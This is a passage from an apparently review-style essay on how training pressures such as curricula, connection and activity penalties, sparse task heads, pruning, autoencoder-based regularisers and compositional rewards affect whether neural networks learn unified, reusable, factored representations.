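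Experiments on curricula, which present training examples in a planned order, are also discouraging. Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur compared thousands of orderings of image data in *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021). On standard datasets, going from easy to hard gave only marginal benefits, and adding examples in random order worked as well or better. The easy-to-hard order did help when training time was short or some labels were wrong. These experiments measured accuracy, so a good order could have improved the networks' internal organisation without affecting the scores. They also ordered pictures by difficulty, rather than teaching a skill before the skills that depend on it.

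Kumar and colleagues do not expect hand-made curricula to solve the problem, because nobody could work out the right order for teaching billions of items, for example whether toasters should come before ovens. They think people also rely on reorganising what they already know, as when someone realises that two overlapping maps show the same place. Language models have no clear equivalent of this deliberate revision, although grokking may sometimes have a similar effect.

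### Letting progress choose the next task

Some systems choose each new task according to what the agents can already do, instead of planning the order in advance. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. It makes new courses by randomly altering old ones, adding features such as gaps and stumps. It discards any that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and favours those that differ most from earlier courses.

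Each course has its own walker, but POET regularly tests whether a walker from one course would do better on another. As on Picbreeder, a skill learned for one purpose can then become useful for another. In one case, a walker had learned to cross flat ground in a low, kneeling posture. Its descendant learned to stand up on a course with stumps, then returned to flat ground and moved faster. Training on flat ground alone had left the original walker stuck with the kneeling gait.

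OMNI-EPIC (2024) extends the approach to tasks written as computer code. A language model reads descriptions of earlier tasks, including ones the agents learned and ones they failed, and writes the program for a new one. Another model judges whether the new task is interestingly different from the others. This allows a much wider range of tasks than POET's obstacle courses, but what counts as interesting depends on a language model trained on text written by people.

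The papers that introduced POET and OMNI-EPIC evaluated the difficulty and variety of the tasks and whether the agents could solve them. They did not measure the agents' representations, so their results do not show whether a well-chosen series of tasks produces reusable parts. A walker that stands up after training on another course has inherited useful weights, but those weights could be as entangled as before. POET would be a good system for testing this, because its networks are small and have a recorded ancestry, like Picbreeder's. Researchers could follow a single mechanism from course to course and compare the final network with one trained on the same courses in random order.

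### Two proposals for rewarding better parts

Environment generators reward agents for what they do in the world. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, propose rewarding an agent for the state of its own knowledge as well. The agent keeps a library, Z, of what it has learned and imagines applying a sequence of edits, ω, which produces a new library, Z′. Its reward, called representational empowerment, is the largest value it can achieve, by varying how it chooses the edits, of

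I(Z′; ω | Z) = H(Z′ | Z) − H(Z′ | Z, ω)

The first term on the right measures how many different libraries the agent could reach, and the second measures how unpredictable the result is once the agent has chosen its edits. If each of four edits reliably leads to a different library, the reward is 2 bits. If every edit leads to one of those four libraries at random, the library varies just as much, but the reward is zero because the agent cannot control the outcome.

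Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns melodies as short programs. It might identify "up" and "down" as special cases of "move", or combine "arpeggio" with "repeat" to make a repeated arpeggio. The reward would penalize a single large network that could generate any melody but changed unpredictably with each small edit. The agent also considers keeping a program only after that program has proved useful in a task.

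No experiment has tested the proposal yet, and its reward does not always favour merging duplicates. If each program allows four predictable edits, keeping "up" and "down" separate gives eight possible single edits, or 3 bits, while merging them into "move" gives four, or 2 bits. The agent therefore gets more reward for keeping both, unless "move" allows more edits or memory use is penalised. The example also starts with programs that are already separate, so it does not explain how separate parts would form inside an ordinary neural network. The reward is also an explicit pressure, because it is designed to shape the agent's representation.

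A 2026 proposal argues that current AI systems mostly search within a fixed set of concepts and have difficulty creating new ones and making them last. It calls this difficulty the "vocabulary gap". It suggests adding operations that create, stabilise and reuse new parts, supported by a lasting memory and by rewards for useful changes to the representation.

The proposal also describes a "verifier gap", where the value of a new part may become clear only after later tasks have used it. Picbreeder's visitors did not have to solve this problem. They could keep a symmetrical picture because they liked it, long before it led to a skull. An automatic system would need another reason to keep a part that isn't useful yet. Like representational empowerment, this is a direction for research and not evidence that the method works.

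### Shared sub-problems or more tasks?

The evidence suggests that sharing sub-problems between tasks matters more than having many tasks, though much of it comes from very small systems. Randomly changing the goal did not produce modules in the evolution experiments. Johnston and Fusi's grid tasks, whose answers were almost unrelated, did not produce an abstract representation on their own. Similarly, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, deliberately divided small artificial networks into modules and found that the modules took on different functions only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable.

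But even when two tasks share a sub-problem exactly, a network may solve it twice. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own input and output units, but the operation and the range of numbers were the same, so one adder would have been enough.

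To find the weights that each sum used, the researchers froze the trained network and trained a mask that switched off as many weights as possible while keeping that sum correct. They then did the reverse and removed all the weights that the first sum needed:

| Network | First sum, after removal | Second sum, after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20% correct | 94% correct |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 2% correct | 100% correct |

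Each network had therefore learned addition twice, in largely separate places. The result was similar when the recurrent network received one pair after the other and could have used the same adder for both, so a shortage of time does not explain the duplication. The feedforward network also processed the pairs one at a time.

In another experiment, networks learned addition and multiplication using the same input and output units. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves a network than on whether the operations are alike. Learning a second adder may be easier than reusing the first, which requires learning to send both pairs of numbers to it and each answer back to the right place.

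This limits what a better choice of goals can achieve. Kashtan and Alon's circuits kept their XOR modules when the goal changed, but each circuit had two of them, one for each pair of inputs. Transformers have an advantage because they apply the same weights at every position in a text, so numbers from different places can reach the same units. That may help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same addition feature in both a table and a citation. But sharing weights across positions does not guarantee reuse. When Csordás and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs to turn written commands into actions, they found weights that served only particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules applied to all of them.

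## Which limits on the network and terms in the loss favour reusable parts?

Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice because nothing in their training favoured sharing one adder over learning a second. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) argues that this is normal. A deep network can fit the same data in many ways, training usually finds a patchwork first, and there is little pressure to unify it once its predictions are good enough. Freeborn expects unification mainly where something strongly favours simpler solutions.

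An engineer can make a network favour simple solutions by limiting the network or adding a term to its loss. But a simple network might have few connections, low activity, few units per task or few distinct patterns of activity, and these kinds of simplicity do not all favour the same solution.

### Charging for connections

Animals have to build and maintain the connections between their neurons. Clune and colleagues argue that modular networks evolved because they need fewer and shorter connections, not because they adapt better. In simulations, the researchers selected some networks for performance alone and others for both performance and low connection cost. The networks selected for both were significantly more modular and also more evolvable.

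In the artificial retina described earlier, a unit that helps to detect a pattern on the left needs only the four left-hand pixels. If it also receives a signal from the right, other units can cancel the effect, so the network may still give perfect answers. Selection for performance alone then does not favour removing the extra connection, but a penalty on every connection does.

The type of charge matters. In the two-input example from the previous section, a network had to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). Three of its possible solutions are:

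| Solution | Connections | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copy each input to its own output | 2 | 2 |
| Send the first input to both outputs | 2 | 2 |
| Set both outputs to the average of the inputs | 4 | 1 |

A penalty on the number of connections rules out averaging but does not distinguish between the other two solutions. If each output sits opposite its own input, a penalty on connection length favours copying, because connections that cross over are longer. A general preference for small weights does not necessarily favour separate parts. Weight decay, the most common penalty in deep learning, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so it favours averaging, the solution that mixes the inputs most.

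Connection costs are also better suited to separating functions than to merging duplicates. If a network had to detect the same pattern in both halves of the retina, one detector could serve both, but the network would need extra connections to carry input from each half to the detector and return the answers. Two detectors with short connections might have a lower total connection cost.

The evidence comes from small evolved networks and concerns the modularity of their wiring, which does not always match how a network divides its functions. Animals face pressure to limit wiring because they have to save material and energy, so any resulting modularity is a side effect, whereas an engineer can add a wiring penalty specifically to obtain modules.

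### Charging for activity

A neuron's firing rate cannot be negative, and firing uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), James Whittington, Will Dorrell, Surya Ganguli and Timothy Behrens proved that if the activity of a network's units cannot be negative, and both activity and weights are penalised, the representation of independent factors with the smallest penalty tends to give each factor its own units.

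The scene from the first section, with one object that is small or large and red or blue, shows why. Take the direct and rotated codes and shift each unit by a constant so that its lowest value is zero, which is the cheapest way to avoid negative values. The cost of an object is the sum of the squared activities:

| Object | Direct code | Cost | Rotated code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small red | 0, 0 | 0 | 1.41, 0 | 2 |
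| large red | 2, 0 | 4 | 2.83, 1.41 | 10 |
| small blue | 0, 2 | 4 | 0, 1.41 | 2 |
| large blue | 2, 2 | 8 | 1.41, 2.83 | 10 |
| **Average** | | **4** | | **6** |

The rotated code has a higher penalty because two factors can push a mixed unit down at the same time. The unit's lowest value is therefore further below its average, so it needs a larger upward shift to avoid going negative. If negative values were allowed, every unit could average zero and both codes would have a penalty of 2.

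The penalty on weights is also necessary, because without it a network could shrink its activity almost to zero and compensate with large weights in the next layer. The penalty does not favour either code here, because the weights needed to read size and colour have the same sum of squares in both.

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024), Dorrell and colleagues later derived a more precise condition, both necessary and sufficient, for units to separate in a linear autoencoder. The factors' extreme values must occur together often enough that mixed units incur a larger penalty than separate ones, but the factors don't have to be independent.

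Suppose 90% of objects are either small red or large blue, split equally, and the other two kinds share the remaining 10% equally. Size and colour are now strongly correlated, but the average cost is still 4 for the direct code and 6 for the rotated code. Now suppose instead that each object has the middle value, 2, for either size or colour, and 1 or 3 for the other. Size and colour are uncorrelated across these four objects, but the direct code costs 3 and the rotated code only 2. The mixed units have a narrower range than the separate ones because no object is extreme in both size and colour. Simon and colleagues' identifiability theorem similarly assumes that every combination of factor values can occur.

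Whittington and colleagues also found that their constraints encouraged disentanglement in several kinds of network, including VAEs. The loss used by Vafidis and colleagues had no term for sparse activity, which could help explain why their networks had units that responded to both factors. But the theory concerns only what each unit encodes. If two circuits compute size for different objects and send it to the same final unit, that unit can satisfy the theory perfectly while the network remains fractured.

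In a brain, the need to limit energy use is an incidental pressure towards separating factors. Many artificial networks already have non-negative units and weight decay for other reasons, but fewer penalise activity. If a penalty on activity is added to separate factors, it is an explicit pressure.

### Letting each task use only a few units

Many-task training can leave the axes of a representation undetermined because each task's head can combine any number of units. Sébastien Lachapelle, Tristan Deleu and colleagues removed this freedom in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2023) by making each head use as few units as possible.

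If one task is to predict size and another is to predict colour, each head needs only one weight with the direct code, for a total of two. With the rotated code, each head needs a weight for each of the two units, for a total of four. DSReg is similar, but it counts the units' effects on pixels, whereas this method counts the units that each task uses.

The theorem allows each task to use several factors. Its main condition is that, for every factor, the tasks that do not use it must together use all the others. If the factors are size, colour and position, this condition is met if some tasks use size and colour, some use colour and position, and some use size and position.

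The condition fails if size matters only in tasks that also use colour. The network could then store size + colour in one unit and colour in another. A task that depends on 2 × size + 3 × colour would become 2 × first unit + 1 × second unit, which still uses two units. Tasks about colour alone would still need one. The mixed code therefore needs no more units per task than a code that stores size and colour separately.

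Tasks that use the same factors must also combine them in sufficiently different ways. If every task about size and colour used only their sum, a single unit that stored the sum would allow sparser heads than two separate units would. When the conditions hold, the sparsest heads that solve the tasks force the representation to match the factors, up to their order and scale.

In tests on rendered images with known factors, sparse heads recovered the individual factors better than heads with an ordinary penalty on the size of their weights. A version for classifying photographs from a few examples was competitive with standard methods, although each task used only a fraction of the representation. This explicit pressure towards sparsity works only if real tasks depend on few factors each. It does not constrain how the encoder computes those factors, so it favours a reusable representation more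 directly than a reusable mechanism.

### Pruning and depth

When Do and colleagues retrained a Picbreeder network but kept its evolved wiring, some of its hidden units became symmetrical. But the result depended heavily on the training settings, and gradient descent never recovered the evolved solution, even though the network could represent it. The network also started with an advantage, because its wiring came from the evolutionary search.

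The researchers therefore looked for a way to find good wiring without an evolved network. Their method, similarity-based pruning, has four steps:

1. Train a fully connected network to draw the picture.
2. In each layer, compare the patterns that the units produce across all the pixels, and match each unit with the one most similar to it.
3. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, delete one of the two units at random.
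4. Train the remaining network again, then repeat.

For the skull, the first round reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 1,404, and the second reduced it to 343. The remaining units showed clearer shapes and more left-right symmetry. This fits the idea that the network had already learned some useful patterns during ordinary training, along with redundant ones.

However, the method deletes much more than duplicates. It counts two patterns as redundant if their cosine similarity is above 1 divided by the number of active units in the layer. With 20 active units, the threshold is only 0.05, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical up to scale. Each round kept about a quarter of the weights, which is roughly what would remain after deleting half the units in every layer. A control that deleted half the units at random would help show whether similarity matters, but the three standard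 pruning methods in the comparison choose what to remove in other ways.

To score the networks, Do and colleagues added 0.5 to one weight at a time and asked a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, to compare the new picture with the original. The score is the proportion of non-zero weights that pass:

| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard pruning methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |
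| Similarity-based pruning, Adam | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity-based pruning, Muon | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Similarity-based pruning, Muon with more internal steps | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Original Picbreeder network | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Adam and Muon are two methods of gradient descent. Muon fitted the pictures more closely than Adam, especially with more steps in its internal calculation. Its networks also scored higher, though even the best of them scored less than half as high as the originals.

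These scores are hard to interpret because the paper describes the test in two conflicting ways. In the main text, a weight passes if the changed picture still shows the same object, so a weight with no effect would pass, as would one that neatly opens the skull's mouth. But the prompt in the appendix tells the model to answer yes if there is a meaningful change, such as a part appearing or disappearing. Neither version tests whether a weight changes only one feature.

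Another problem is that adding 0.5 disturbs a network with small weights more than one with large weights, so the test may favour some networks regardless of how they are organised. Do and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is imperfect, but report that the scores agree with how organised the hidden units look in pictures, which are better evidence than the scores.

The network's depth also mattered. Pruning produced organised units in the skull's 12-layer network, but not when the researchers used 11 or 13 layers and kept everything else the same. The score also peaked at a particular depth for the other pictures. Do and colleagues explain that a shallow network has too few stages to combine the parts, while extra layers and units provide more ways to build the same part twice, so organised solutions make up a smaller share of all the solutions that fit.

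Their mathematics does not fully support their claim that, at the best width and depth, gradient descent has essentially only one kind of solution to find. By their formula, at most 0.26% of the solutions for a picture made of three parts are organised, even at the best size. They also tested the theory on networks that received the separate factors as inputs, so the test does not show that the right depth helps a network discover factors.

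The right depth may be hard to find in practice. Do and colleagues predict it from how well the picture compresses as an image file, since complex pictures tend to need more layers. Their evaluation allowed an error of up to six layers in either direction, but a difference of one layer was enough to ruin the skull's organisation.

The method also failed when one network learned to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, with an extra input to select the picture. After pruning, its hidden units showed no clear organisation. The researchers suggest that each picture needs a different depth. This is discouraging for larger networks, which have to learn many things at once. But the three pictures have little in common, so the experiment does not show what would happen with similar pictures, such as several skulls.

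Pruning is an explicit pressure here because it is meant to reveal organised parts. A limit on depth is incidental if an engineer chooses it to save computation, but explicit if they search for the depth that gives the neatest units.

Kumar and colleagues suggested that pruning a network and then retraining it might unify it. They are less certain about mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of many sub-networks. Separate experts might make the network better factored by keeping unrelated functions apart, but they might also make it less unified, because each expert might have to learn the same principle for itself.

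### Training a second network to judge the first

All the penalties so far require someone to decide in advance what makes a network simple. *Are UFOs Real?* instead trains a second network, called a unified factored organizer (UFO), to evaluate simplicity.

The UFO is an autoencoder, which squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to reconstruct it. Its input is the activity of the main network. In one version, it receives the values of a single hidden unit at all 65,536 pixels of a picture, and the narrow layer holds only two numbers. It can reconstruct the unit's pattern well only if the pattern has regularities that the UFO has learned. The main network's loss is

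task error + λ × the UFO's reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. Each training step has two parts. The main network first adjusts its weights to reduce this loss while the UFO stays fixed, which pushes its activity towards patterns that the UFO can reconstruct. The UFO then learns from the same activity, recorded before that adjustment, while the main network stays fixed.

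Three details help this method work. Rescaling each unit's activity to a fixed mean and variance prevents the main network from reducing the error just by making its activity smaller. λ starts at zero and rises gradually, so the main network can begin to learn the task first. The UFO learns only from the activity it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might learn to reproduce the irregular patterns, which would put less pressure on the main network to change them.

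Another version compresses the activity of a whole layer, one input at a time. It encourages the units to vary together in only a few ways, whereas the unit-by-unit version encourages each unit to follow a regular pattern.

The researchers tested both versions on networks trained to draw the Picbreeder butterfly. With a UFO, the hidden units were more symmetrical than after ordinary training and more often showed recognisable features of the butterfly. Both UFO networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The results varied with the random seed, and the published pictures show successful runs.

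The other experiment used the division problems modulo 97 described earlier, and measured how many steps a two-layer transformer needed to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. The fastest UFO compressed attention weights, which determine how much information each head takes from each earlier token. The table gives the median of eight runs:

| Training | Steps to 99% | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
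| Weight decay only | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and UFO | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and UFO that learns from all activity | 38,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Neither | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| UFO only | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |

The UFO reduced the number of steps about 12-fold with weight decay and 114-fold without it. A UFO that compressed a whole layer's attention weights was slightly slower without weight decay, taking 16,000 steps, but succeeded in all eight runs.

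These multiples depend on the baseline. The researchers chose a weight decay that made the transformer generalise reliably after about 100,000 steps, and they tuned the UFO by trial and error. Each step with a UFO also takes more computation, so the saving in time or energy would be smaller than the saving in steps.

It is also unclear how much the UFO has to learn. When the layer version compressed the activity of ordinary units, a UFO with fixed random weights reduced training from 98,000 steps to 41,000, and a trained one reduced it to 31,000, so much of the benefit came from the narrow layer alone. But in the unit-by-unit version for attention, only one of eight runs with a fixed UFO succeeded.

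One of the least effective versions compressed ordinary units one at a time. It was also the version most similar to the one that gave the butterfly's units their regular patterns. With weight decay, it only halved the number of steps, and without weight decay, only one run in eight succeeded. The two experiments therefore do not show that the same change in the hidden units produced both the neater pictures and the large speed-up.

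### Is regular activity the same as factored function?

A UFO explicitly favours regular activity, and its designers hope this will produce a unified factored representation. Kumar and colleagues warn that such a representation is not the same as a compressed one. The most compact network for drawing a skull might have no separate control for closing an eye or opening the jaw.

The unit-by-unit UFO could even discourage units that control only one eye, because such a unit breaks the skull's symmetry and its pattern may be harder to compress than one that shows both eyes. A network could satisfy the UFO with perfectly symmetrical units without being able to make the skull wink.

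A UFO also doesn't necessarily remove duplicates, because if one regular pattern is easy to reconstruct, so are ten copies of it. The butterfly network trained with the unit-by-unit version had many redundant units. They looked much neater than the units from ordinary training, but redundancy is a sign of a fractured representation.

The layer version has a different limitation. If a layer's activity depends only on size and colour, two numbers can describe it whether the code is direct, rotated or curved. A sufficiently flexible autoencoder could reconstruct all three codes from two numbers, so the penalty would not favour the one with separate factors.

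Weight sweeps would be a more direct test of the butterfly networks. If the UFO had produced a unified and factored network, changing some weights should resize both wings together without changing the body. For the division problems, the best test would be to disable a component and check whether accuracy falls evenly across all the problems. Faster generalisation is useful, but it does not show that the network uses one mechanism.

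Total variation is a simpler measure of regularity. It adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so the row 0, 0, 1, 1 scores 1 and the row 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 3. *Are UFOs Real?* notes that a 2026 undergraduate thesis by Kevin Xu applies this kind of measure to the hidden units of picture-drawing networks. A penalty on total variation would discourage the fine, irregular detail that ordinary training produces, but it would not reward reuse. A unit that draws both wings scores about twice as much as a unit that draws one, so one shared unit incurs about the same penalty as two separate ones.

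### Rewarding the output instead of the network

Another approach is to reward a network for what it produces. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of how much new structure appears when parts are combined. For example, if two pieces of a program each contain the same long block of code once, turning the block into a reusable function would shorten the combined program but not either piece alone. The function is therefore new structure that appears only in the whole.

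For two parts, a and b, of a whole, x, the measure is

C = K(mₓ | mₐ, m_b)

Here m is the simplest model that gives the shortest total description of an object, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces the model of the whole from the models of the parts. C is close to zero if the parts are unrelated, because the model of the whole then just places their models side by side. It is also close to zero if both parts follow the same model. No program can calculate K exactly in general, so the researchers approximate it.

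To generate pictures, they used NEAT, as Picbreeder did, but replaced the visitors' choices with a reward based on C. They divided each picture into patches and fitted a small neural network to each patch. They measured how much the networks for four neighbouring patches had to change to match a network fitted to the larger square containing them. The reward was high if new structure appeared at every scale.

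Three runs used the compositional reward, and three used a reward for the total amount of structure. The structure reward tended to produce unrelated bands of colour. The compositional reward produced pictures with repeated shapes and a common theme. The networks had similar numbers of units, connections and layers under both rewards, but with the compositional reward, more hidden units sent their output to several later units.

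This search uses no people and no target picture, so it bears on how Picbreeder's networks became organised. The reward depends only on the picture, so any reuse of parts inside the network is a side effect.

A unit with many outgoing connections might provide a useful shape to several features, or it might make unrelated features change together, so it is not necessarily a reusable part. The compositional reward favoured more interconnected networks, whereas a connection cost favours fewer links between functions. Sweeping the weights of both sets of networks would help to determine which kind of sharing occurred, because the wiring alone is not enough to tell.

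### Cost, scale and measurement

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they add and in what their tests measured:

| Method | Extra computation | Tests | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection cost | Low | Small evolved networks | Modular wiring, evolvability |
| Activity cost | Low | Small networks and VAEs | Whether units encode single factors |
| Sparse task heads | A separate fit for each task during training | Rendered images and photographs | Recovery of factors, accuracy on new tasks |
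| Similarity-based pruning | Repeated training and a search over depths | Networks that draw one picture | Pictures of units, a model's judgements |
| UFO | A second network trained alongside the first | One picture and a two-layer transformer | Pictures of units, steps to generalise |
| Compositional reward | Many small networks fitted to each picture | 64 × 64 pictures | Wiring, appearance of the pictures |

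The compositional reward is by far the most demanding for its scale. Each picture needs 85 small networks for its patches, not counting the adjustments between them. A run of 600 generations with 200 pictures each could require about ten million of these networks.

A penalty on connections or activity would be much easier to add to a large model, but there is only weak evidence that either one merges duplicated mechanisms. UFOs are harder to scale. The unit-by-unit version, which generalised fastest, needs a fixed position for every possible input. This is feasible for the division task, which has 9,312 inputs, but a language model has far too many. The layer version avoids this problem, but it has been tested only on fixed-length inputs in which each position always has the same role.
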